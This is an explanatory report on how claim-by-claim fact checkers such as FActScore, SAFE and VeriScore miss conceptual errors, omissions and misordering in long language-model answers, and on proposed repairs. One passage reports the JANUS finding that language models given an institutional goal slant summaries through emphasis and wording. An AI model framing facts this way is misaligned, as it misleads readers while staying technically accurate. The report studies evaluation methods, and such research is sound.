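# Detecting conceptual errors that pass claim-by-claim fact checking

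## What is a conceptual error that claim checking misses?

Claim-by-claim fact checking, also called decompose-then-verify, is used to judge long texts, especially those written by large language models. An evaluator splits the text into short statements, checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and combines the results, usually as the share of statements that the source supports. This works well for errors within a single statement, such as a wrong date or a made-up award. But a text can rest on a wrong understanding of its subject even when every statement in it is true, and checking the statements one at a time doesn't detect that kind of error.

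Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a screening test detects 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. Someone who has just tested positive asks a language model what to do. The model replies that the test detects 90% of cases, that it gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people, that the person has tested positive, and that early treatment helps. These claims are all true. But the model then advises the person to begin treatment as soon as possible, tell their family, and arrange several months off work, as if they were probably ill.

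The person is probably healthy. Take 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and nine of those ten test positive. Of the 990 who do not have it, about 89 test positive anyway. That makes 98 positive results, of which nine come from people who are ill, so the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease is 9 in 98, or roughly 9%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same figure:

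(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

The model's reply is an invention, and "the screening example" will mean that reply from here on. The numbers are real teaching material. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, used them for breast cancer screening and put the question to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them answered that a woman with a positive result had an 80% to 90% chance of cancer. Another 19% said 1%. Medical students do little better with problems of this kind. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 of them a problem of the same structure about poisonous mushrooms, and only about a third got it right. On a second problem, which gave counts of people instead of percentages, 68% did. (The two problems also differed in content, so the format may not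 explain the whole gap.)

### Definitions

An atomic claim is a short statement of one piece of information, which an evaluator extracts from a longer text to check on its own. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines an "atomic fact" in much the same way, drawing on earlier work that broke texts down for verification, and gives every fact equal weight in its score. Factual precision is the share of a text's atomic claims that the evidence supports. The evidence supports all four atomic claims in the screening example, so its factual precision is 100%. The advice to "tell the family" is not counted because it is neither true nor false.

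If the model had written "you probably have the disease", a checker with the right evidence could have caught the error. It gets through because the reader infers the false claim, which the model never wrote.

A conceptual error is a misunderstanding of how the facts in an answer relate, what they imply or which of them matter, even where each stated fact is true. The error belongs to a particular answer, but it may come from a misconception, which is a stable wrong idea that produces the same kind of mistake across many questions. This definition follows *Misconceptions Reconceived* (Smith, diSessa and Roschelle, 1994), which uses the word for a student's conception that produces a systematic pattern of errors. One of its examples is a pupil who compares decimals by ignoring the decimal point and reading them as whole numbers. This pupil correctly answers that 3.671 is larger than 3.4, but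 the same rule leads them to answer wrongly that 3.15 is larger than 3.4.

The mistake about positive results looks like a misconception in this sense because it recurs across people and problems. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, a trial with medical students, cites earlier research in which both students and professionals confused the chance of illness after a positive result with the test's detection rate, and didn't account for how rare the disease was. A single reply from a language model can show only a conceptual error. Finding out whether a misconception lies behind it requires more questions about other tests and diseases.

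Education researchers disagree about the term "misconception". Smith and his co-authors accept the evidence that wrong ideas can be widespread and can survive teaching, but they reject the conclusion that teachers must root them out and replace them, because learners build correct knowledge from those same ideas. *Misconceptions Are “So Yesterday!”*, an essay addressed to biology educators, goes further and recommends dropping the term. Its review of 41 articles found that many never defined "misconception", and that some used it for deeply held ideas and others for any passing mistake. This disagreement is mostly about how people learn. The definition above depends on whether a mistake recurs, since that is what matters for evaluating an answer.

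Conceptual errors are easy to confuse with other faults. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) gave GPT-4, a model long since superseded, the correct solutions to a mock statistics exam and had it write feedback on 70 students' answers. They found errors of several kinds in 167 of 2,389 pieces of feedback. In one, the model mentioned birds and fish when discussing a table that covered only dogs and cats. This is an invented fact, which anyone can spot by looking at the table. In ten others, it rejected a student's correct figure of 0.3021 euros because the sample solution gave 30 cents. This is close to a calculation slip, which can be fixed by redoing the sum. But in eight cases the model confused ordinal variables, whose values have a natural order, with variables that only name categories. This is a conceptual error, and redoing a sum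 doesn't fix it, because the student is left with the wrong idea of what the variable is. Herklotz et al. assumed, but did not measure, that such smooth, wrong explanations would do more lasting harm than obvious blunders.

Deliberate deception differs from conceptual error in its cause. A clinic's marketer might know that most positive results are false alarms and still send out the screening reply to fill appointments. The marketer understands what the results mean, but the text and its factual precision are the same as if the writer had misunderstood them.

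### Four forms of the error

The four types of error below are this report's own grouping of cases that linguists, educators and computer scientists have described separately. They are wrong links between true facts, omission or wrong emphasis, a correct answer to a different question from the one meant, and a correct definition that its author cannot apply. One answer can fall under several types.

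Wrong links between claims often go unstated, because ordinary language lets a writer suggest a connection without asserting it. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses a sentence in which John has a fight with Marilyn and decides to break up with her. Most readers assume that the fight came first and helped to cause the decision. If John had made up his mind the week before, both halves of the sentence would still be true, and an evaluator who checked them separately would pass both. A logically valid inference can also mislead. If tariffs for France will rise by 10%, it follows that they will rise if interest rates do not fall. But readers of that second statement conclude that a fall in interest rates would stop the rise, which nothing supports. Using examples and earlier findings from linguistics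 and cognitive science, Chan and colleagues show that this failure is possible and give reasons to think it is systematic, but they do not measure how often it occurs.

Scientific misinformation often takes this form. *Missci* (2024) reconstructs false claims about science as arguments, each with an accurate premise from a real publication and a fallacious step that leads to the conclusion. In one case, the publication reported a finding about a virus's spike protein, and the claim applied it to mRNA vaccines by assuming that the viral and vaccine proteins behave identically. A checker may well catch the conclusion here because it is stated, but the fallacious step is harder to catch because it is usually left for the reader to make. The Munich exam feedback contains a milder example. In 14 cases, GPT-4 printed one valid formula for chi-squared, a measure of association between two categorical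 variables, but explained a different valid way of computing it, so the explanation did not match the formula the student saw.

The most obvious fault in the screening example is omission, since the reply leaves out the one number that would have changed the advice. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tests for this kind of damage when several language models discuss a news story. Its evaluation prompt lists the article's atomic facts and the subset that survived the discussion, and the evaluator judges whether the subset alone would give a reader a significantly wrong understanding of the event. A subset can retain much of the article and still mislead if the missing facts are the caveats, constraints or counterevidence.

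Emphasis can also slant a text, even when no facts are left out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language-model configurations six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, across 160 invented scenarios. Each model wrote a neutral summary and then a second one in the role of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts appeared. On a measure where dropping one unfavourable fact from a summary counts as 0.33, the average shift never exceeded 0.04. However, the favourable facts appeared earlier and the wording became more favourable, so that a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". On a scale that scores each mention of a fact from −1 to 1, the wording shifted by 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the model. These scores do not measure what readers go on to believe, and they are not evidence of a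 misunderstanding, since the models were pursuing a goal.

Sometimes a correct answer is to a different question from the one asked. Ninety per cent is the right answer to "how often does the test catch people who are ill?", but the person with the positive result wanted to know how often people with positive results are ill. The two questions sound alike, and most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists answered the second with a figure close to 90 per cent. The same confusion can arise with public claims. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works, points out that whether unemployment is falling depends on the period and the revision of the data used. Kekatos and colleagues find the danger greatest in systems that translate a sentence into logic and then prove it. If the translation changes the meaning, the proof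 is valid but establishes a different claim. They knew of research that measures this failure in legal reasoning, but of none that does so in fact-checking.

A reply can also include a correct definition that its author cannot use. The reply in the screening example could add, "The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who actually have the disease." This correctly defines the quantity that matters, but if the advice stayed the same, the reply would gain a true atomic claim and be no better. Teachers know this pattern well. Smith and colleagues describe college students who turn "four people order cheesecake for every five who order strudel" into the equation 4C = 5S, which is backwards, whether they are given the information in sentences, pictures or tables. The mistake can persist after students have learned the correct approach, and sometimes exists alongside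 it. Research on multiplication reviewed in the same article found that early mistaken models still influenced learners whose formal knowledge had become sound, so asking such students for the definition would not reveal the error.

### Understanding and true belief

Philosophers have debated this gap for decades, and many hold that a person can have many true beliefs about a subject without understanding it. Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), says that to understand is "to grasp explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". The screening example lacks the connection between how rare the disease is and what a positive result means.

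Catherine Elgin makes a more radical argument in *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023). Science gives us understanding through models, idealisations and outright distortions, so she concludes that understanding a subject cannot consist exclusively of true beliefs. For example, a physics teacher who explains gas pressure using molecules that take up no space says something false but still teaches the class something. If Elgin is right, counting true statements can be too lenient, giving the screening example full marks, or too harsh, marking down the physics lesson.

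According to Alison Hills, understanding why something is true takes "cognitive control", the ability to work with the relation between a claim and the reason for it and to draw further inferences from that relation. Someone may accept on another's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. Elgin and others make a related point about new cases, which the encyclopedia illustrates with car mechanics who can make sense of engines they have never seen. Somebody who understood the screening result could say whether the 9% would rise or fall if the disease were more common.

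Other philosophers see no need to treat understanding as a special state. On their view, to understand why a house burned down is to know what caused the fire, such as faulty wiring. Grimm (2006) defends a version of this view in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, and Sliwa argues in *Understanding and Knowing* that understanding requires nothing beyond knowledge. Sullivan replies in *Understanding* that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of abilities as understanding, since even knowing that a traffic light is red requires the ability to tell if it were another colour. Kareem Khalifa calls these abilities "especially unspecial" because scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another.

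In Duncan Pritchard's example, a person who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause but will still want to ask how it does so. The natural explanation is that this person doesn't yet know how the cause produces the effect.

The dispute affects how to test an answer. If understanding is knowledge of causes and explanations, the reply in the screening example lacks one proposition, that most positive results come from healthy people because the disease is rare. An evaluator could put that proposition on a checklist. On Hills's account the checklist would help less, since a model might state the proposition and still give the same bad advice about the next test. Neither camp thinks the four true statements in the reply amount to understanding the result.

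## How does claim-by-claim fact checking work?

Most claim checkers now use language models. They split the text into claims, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, find evidence, judge the claim, and combine the verdicts.

### The five steps

To split a text, the evaluator gives a language model one sentence at a time, with a few worked examples and an instruction to break the sentence into independent facts. The screening example splits into its four true claims, but tools differ in how they handle the advice. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) tells the model to skip advice, opinions and fiction, so the checker never looks at the advice, which is the only part of the reply that could hurt the reader.

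Each claim then has to make sense on its own. Nobody can look up "it gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people" without knowing what "it" is, so a model replaces the pronoun with the name of the test. FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, lacks this step. Song and colleagues found that it produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't identify the person.

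Evidence comes from a fixed source such as Wikipedia, or from a web search. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet of text. A model then compares the claim with this evidence and marks the claim as supported or unsupported. "Unsupported" includes claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. When three people judged 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found support for 55%, a contradiction for 3%, and no clear answer for the other 42%. A text can therefore score low because the search failed rather than because the text is false.

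Last comes the score. Min and colleagues use factual precision:

FActScore of a text = supported atomic claims / all atomic claims

A language model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over all the prompts it answers, leaving out refusals. The screening example scores 4/4, or 100%. If early treatment made no difference, the score would be 3/4, or 75%. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a sentence as supported only if every claim in it is. The screening example also meets this rule.

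### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues developed their method on biographies because facts about a person's life are mostly definite and Wikipedia covers many people. Their formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. Both assumptions suit biographies better than a subject like economics. They had three commercial systems of the time write biographies of 183 people, then paid freelancers to correct the splits and check the claims. They assigned two freelancers to a tenth of the data, and the two agreed 96% of the time for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

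Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, with a reported error of less than 2%. This error is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system. Wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out, so single verdicts are wrong more often than that. The figure also depends on picking the best variant of the checker for each system. The variant that came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI.

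SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added two steps after the split, one to clarify vague references and a relevance check to drop claims not worth verifying. Song and colleagues found that the relevance check also removed claims that evidence could have settled, and noted that the evaluation of SAFE had used only FActScore's biographies.

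VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, gives a language model the neighbouring sentences while it splits a text into claims, so that it can resolve pronouns as it goes. It extracts only claims that evidence could settle. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The raters also gave their own verdicts on 50 claims, and all three agreed on 82% of them (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement between people shows that the task is well defined. Song and colleagues then compared four language models with the human verdicts and chose GPT-4o, which came closest.

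SAFE and VeriScore also try to stop a model from scoring well by saying very little. Both use a measure called F1@K, which combines factual precision with a form of recall:

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers that models give in the same domain. Suppose K is 8. The screening example has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. It loses points only for being short, not for leaving out how rare the disease is. Adding the missing 1% prevalence would raise the score to 0.77, while adding four true sentences about the clinic's opening hours instead would raise it to 1.

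### What the method does well

Claim checking is good at finding invented details. PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was its Pitcher of the Week. Few readers would notice the mistake, and a single grade for the whole biography would not show where it was. Grading each sentence is also too coarse, because Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A claim checker produces a list where anyone can find the failed claim and open the evidence.

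Automated checking is also cheap. Min and colleagues scored 6,500 biographies automatically and estimated that the same work would have cost $26,000 if done by people. The biographies came from 13 sources, 12 models and one set of human texts, and the two best variants of their tool ranked these sources almost identically. Checking many texts also reveals patterns that a handful would not show. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start.

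### How laboratories and benchmarks measure factuality in 2026

Magomere and colleagues call this pipeline the dominant framework for verifying long AI-written texts, and researchers are still refining it. *EAVer* (2026) gives the whole job to a single AI agent. The agent lists the claims, rates its confidence in each, and groups them by the person or thing they are about. It searches only when a group contains a claim it is unsure of, and at most eight times. This saves a lot of searching, but if the agent is confident about every claim in a group, it won't look for evidence that could correct its mistakes there. The project's 1,447 saved runs contain 19,334 verdicts, or about 13 per run.

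AI companies report a mixture of factuality measures. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 models of 2025, uses FActScore and LongFact, a set of prompts introduced with SAFE. The model gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 1.0% on FActScore and a lower rate on LongFact. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers real conversations, in which 4.5% of the same model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major false claim. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. About 95% of gpt-5-thinking's responses therefore had no major false claim for a checker to find, though some may still have badly misled readers in other ways.

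OpenAI continued to count claims in 2026. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a secondary source, the company advertised GPT-5.5 Instant as producing 52.5% fewer "hallucinated claims" than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a measure for whole responses. The company had the new model respond to conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then recorded whether the response contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one.

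OpenAI has published little about how it grades such tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the hallucination rate in the launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card gave "barely any details" of the internal test, not even the number of items. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a grader split the responses into claims before grading them.

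Other developers use a different kind of test. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training AI models for national use, lists two for factuality. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short questions, each with one indisputable answer. FACTS Grounding has 860 tasks in which a model writes a long response based on a supplied document, and three AI judges decide whether the document supports the response. Neither is designed to test whether a model understands its subject.

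### Why the score depends on the split

A sentence's score can depend on how it is split into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If a splitter separates every detail, it produces four claims, two of them true, and the sentence scores 50%. If it stops at "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both claims are false and the sentence scores 0%.

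Splitting too finely causes a different problem, because overlapping claims count more than once. SAFE split a remark containing one fact and one opinion about Napoleon's last home into four claims of equal weight: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

Wanner and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the splitter, the tool that breaks sentences into claims. They used the same checker throughout, on biographies that Min and colleagues had generated with 12 language models. They also checked how many of the resulting claims were in the original sentences.

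| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt by Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| PredPatt, based on grammar rules | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt based on Bertrand Russell's logic | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

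Wanner and colleagues conclude that the score is sensitive to the splitter, though most of the spread comes from one splitter, PredPatt. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", which can't be confirmed in an encyclopedia. The other five splitters differ by only 2.3 points on average, even though one makes twice as many claims as another. A bad splitter can still change how the models rank. GPT-4 came first with all five of those splitters but third with PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

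Splitting a text into claims can make the verdicts more or less accurate, depending on the splitter and the verifier. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared checking a text whole with checking it in pieces, using three splitters, three verifiers and four datasets. It measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. On 382 claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the accuracy of AlignScore, a weak verifier, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of MiniCheck, a stronger one, from 80.0% to 71.1%. On 184 longer ChatGPT responses, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, VeriScore's splitter raised accuracy by two points, while FActScore's lowered it by more than seven.

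Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

accuracy without splitting = A(whole text) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(short claims) × (1 − E)

Here A is how often the verifier is right about a text of that length when nothing else goes wrong, e is the chance that one search misleads it, and E is the combined error from splitting and from many searches. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15% (invented figures). If a weak verifier's A is 70% for whole texts and 85% for short claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 67% to 72%. If a strong verifier's A rises only from 90% to 92%, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 86% to 78%. Hu and colleagues did not measure e and E separately, but they varied the length of the texts. Results were best when a text was split into no more claims than it had sentences.

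Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, trace the mixed results to a different cause, which is whether each sub-claim arrives with its own evidence. They took 399 rumours from Twitter about five breaking news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students judged the sub-claims and marked the sentences in news articles that settled them. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the rumours that had proved true or false. It scored as follows on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1:

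- 0.564 with the whole rumour and all its evidence
- 0.587 with the sub-claims, the students' verdicts on them, and all the evidence repeated after each one
- 0.627 with the sub-claims, the students' verdicts, and only the matching evidence beside each one
- 0.549 with the sub-claims and matching evidence, but no verdicts

The best result needs correct verdicts on the parts before the checker judges the whole, and a working checker doesn't have those. When Qwen supplied its own verdicts, it scored 0.596 with the matched evidence and 0.434 with the repeated evidence, though these runs used a smaller test set and varied more. On MMM-Fact, a large general dataset without matched evidence, splitting claims lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. Akhter and colleagues used one main model and fixed sets of evidence, so a checker that searches the open web could do better or worse.

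### What better tools can and cannot fix

All of these are faults of execution, and they have remedies. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for errors in a split and revise it. With FActScore's splitter, this raised accuracy on the ChatGPT responses from 57.9% to 67.0%. Magomere and colleagues trained a small model to split text to suit the verifier. Its average F1 over six test settings was 71.8%, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5% for FActScore's. It also made only about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's prompt.

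Their splitter also has to name any causal, temporal or other relations in a sentence before dividing it. For example, Song and colleagues quote a sentence claiming that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct. A crude split gives "Andrew Johnson was impeached" and "impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct", and loses the claim that one led to the other. A good splitter keeps the two together so that the checker can look for evidence of the link.

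But a better splitter can preserve a link only if the text states it. In the screening example, no sentence connects the test result to the rarity of the disease, so there is no link to preserve. Every statement in the reply is true, so any splitter that adds nothing of its own will produce only true claims, and the reply will score 100% if the checker has the right evidence.

Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit, warning that FActScore may not suit writing that involves "implicit deception". They print a short biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but leaves out a key event. It describes how Mary lost her place in the line of succession but not how she got it back, so a reader can't tell how she became queen.

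A checker could add "you are probably ill", the claim that readers will infer, and look for evidence for it, but this goes against current good practice. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting every claim that the original sentence does not support, because such claims are usually fabricated by the splitter and make the score less accurate.

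## What is lost when a text is split into claims?

Suppose two models answer the person who has just tested positive. Both replies contain the four true claims from the screening example and a fifth true claim, that the disease affects 1% of people. One model then advises a second test before any treatment, and the other advises starting treatment at once. VeriScore skips advice, so it extracts the same five claims from each reply and gives the good reply and the bad reply the same score.

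Better evidence and more accurate verdicts would not separate the two replies, because a claim-by-claim score depends only on the verdicts on the separate claims:

score = f(verdict on claim 1, verdict on claim 2, ..., verdict on claim n)

If two texts yield the same claims, and the checker treats a claim the same way wherever it came from, the texts will get the same verdicts and the same score, even if they imply different things. This holds for factual precision and F1@K. It also holds for an average that gives important claims more weight, because both texts contain the same important claims.

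Researchers often rate a grader by its AUC. This is the chance that the grader scores a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(good text scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect grader gets 100%. A claim-by-claim score always rates the two replies equally, so its AUC on them is exactly 50%. The same is true of any collection of such pairs, because each good text is paired with a bad one that has the same score. A random good text is therefore as likely to score below a random bad one as above it.

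The argument doesn't show how often such pairs occur. Many bad answers contain at least one false claim, which a claim checker can find. Real splitters may also word the same fact differently in two texts, which changes the scores slightly. The argument no longer applies if the score also uses information about the whole text, such as which person each claim is about or the order of events. Several proposed repairs use such information.

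### Who each claim is about

Wikipedia has separate pages for two men named Dick Hanley, one a swimmer and the other known for American football. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, report that Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a biography of "Dick Hanley" that combined the swimmer's birth year, 1936, with the other man's death year, 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so its FActScore is 100% even though it describes a person who never existed.

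To find out how often models do this, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people who share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. They gave five models the five Wikipedia passages that best matched each name and asked for a biography based on them. One biography received a FActScore of 100% even though it merged three men called John Hemming and wrongly credited an explorer of the Amazon with another man's physics degree.

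Their repair, D-FActScore, groups the claims before checking them. Two claims go into the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they were about the same person. The checker then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and uses only that page as evidence:

D-FActScore = claims that their own group's page supports / all claims

The John Hemming biography scores 71% on this measure. The grouping depends on how the whole paragraph reads, so the identical-claims argument doesn't apply. A biography that made clear it was describing several John Hemmings could contain the same facts and score 100%.

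Chiang and Lee hired three people to score 100 biographies from each of three models by both methods.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between different people. They also built an automatic version of D-FActScore, which ranks the three models in the same order but overstates their scores by up to eight points.

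These models are from 2023, and ChatGPT already kept most namesakes apart, so merged biographies may well be rarer now. The repair also needs evidence already sorted by person. Wikipedia provides this, but Chiang and Lee expect it to be much harder to find on the open web.

A more general approach is to show the checker some context along with each claim. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) points out that if the context is written into the claim, the checker may judge the wrong fact, because the longer claim contains several. For example, a true claim that a Mexican wrestler "began his wrestling career" failed after a model had added another wrestler's name to it as an alias. The paper's method gives the checker both the short claim and the long one, and asks it to judge only the short one, using the long one to work out what it refers to. The claim about the wrestler then passes.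 Context can also expose a false claim. "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" passes by itself, but fails once the checker knows that the sitcom was *The Matt Payne Show*.

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze tested the method on Min and colleagues' biographies, and it raised the average score from 35.9% to 51.6% on an identical set of short claims. About 16.5% of the claims changed from unsupported to supported, as in the wrestler example, and only 0.5% changed the other way. The experiment didn't establish how many of the changes were right. If most were, FActScore had been counting many true claims as unsupported because it was unclear whom they were about. Clarifying whom a claim is about doesn't help with the two replies to the positive test, where every claim is already clear.

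### Order and cause

Splitting a story into claims also loses the order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a writer moves the outing to the beginning, the same facts suggest that it provoked Mike's violence, and some of the blame shifts to Amy.

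Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from stories of this kind. It has 1,303 cases, 666 from transcripts of television series and 637 from books, each with an accurate summary. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, broke each summary into a list of events in chronological order. A program then shuffled the list by a controlled amount:

disorder = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events

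Six events form 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and gives a disorder of 1/15, or about 0.07. Zheng and colleagues made four false versions of each summary, with disorder between 0.80 and 0.90 in the easiest to detect and between 0.05 and 0.15 in the hardest. gpt-4o-mini wrote each version by adding one event at a time, with the instruction that the new event happened after everything so far. It also paraphrased every text, true or false, with devices such as flashbacks. Two people reviewed 200 of the false versions and found that at least 96% at each level of difficulty had changed the meaning, while at least 98% had kept the events intact.

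A grader receives the source and a summary, and gives the summary a score. These are some of the AUCs:

| Grader | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using gpt-4o-mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.45% |
| AlignScore, which checks sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, reading the whole summary | 61.1% | 54.4% | 58.71% |
| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole summary | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.49% |
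| gpt-4o-mini, reading the whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.23% |

FActScore performs almost exactly as expected from the identical-claims argument. The model it uses, gpt-4o-mini, was the best existing grader when it read the whole summary, so a weak model doesn't explain the result. Splitting the summary into claims lowered its score by nearly 14 points. AlignScore does slightly better than FActScore, probably because it splits the summary into sentences, and a sentence sometimes contains two events and so preserves their order.

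The repair that Zheng and colleagues propose, DoveScore, separates events from descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", which have no place in a sequence. It checks every fact against the source, then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here E is the share of events that are correct, D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, O is 1 minus the disorder, and α is the share of all facts that are events. Suppose a summary has six events and two descriptive facts, all true, but three of the 15 pairs of events are reversed. Then α is 0.75, O is 0.8, and the score is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.85. FActScore would give the same summary a score of 1.

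DoveScore had an average AUC of 65.25%, far better than FActScore and about one point better than gpt-4o-mini given the whole text. On the hardest lies it scored 57.9%, slightly below gpt-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B given the whole summary. This is partly because the formula measures how much of the order is wrong, not whether the wrong part matters. If only one pair in the six-event summary were reversed, the score would be 0.95, even if that pair was Amy's outing and Mike's violence.

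The models that read whole summaries were gpt-4o-mini, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. All are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones, so the 64% is a poor guide to what a current model could do with the whole text. FActScore's 50%, by contrast, follows from the design of the score, so a stronger model using the same design should do no better. MontageLie consists of machine-written summaries of fiction, so it shows that graders can miss this kind of distortion but not how common it is in ordinary answers.

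The order of events is also only a clue to what caused what. Chiang and Lee imagine a writer who claims that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the "because" is absurd. D-FActScore would not catch the error, as they acknowledge, since it is clear which mountain and city the sentence means. DoveScore would probably miss it too, because neither fact is an event.

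### What a text leaves out

Factual precision doesn't measure missing facts, even when the claims are weighted. If every claim in a reply is true, any weighted average of the verdicts is still 100%. To penalise an omission, an evaluator needs a list of what the reply should have contained.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, generate that list automatically. Their system searches for documents about the question, extracts facts from them, and removes duplicates. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The system rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them into an importance score. Another prompt asks which of the facts the reply covers:

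weighted recall = importance of the covered facts / importance of all the listed facts

Suppose the list for the screening question has five facts, with these invented importance scores out of 2:

| Fact on the list | Importance | In the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| About 9% of people with a positive result are ill | 2.0 | No |
| The disease affects 1% of people | 1.5 | No |
| The test detects 90% of cases | 1.0 | Yes |
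| The test gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people | 1.0 | Yes |
| Early treatment helps | 0.5 | Yes |

The original reply covers three of the five facts, so its ordinary recall is 60%. Its weighted recall is 2.5/6, or 42%, while its factual precision is still 100%. The reply would deserve a low mark here, and anyone reading the results could see which facts were missing.

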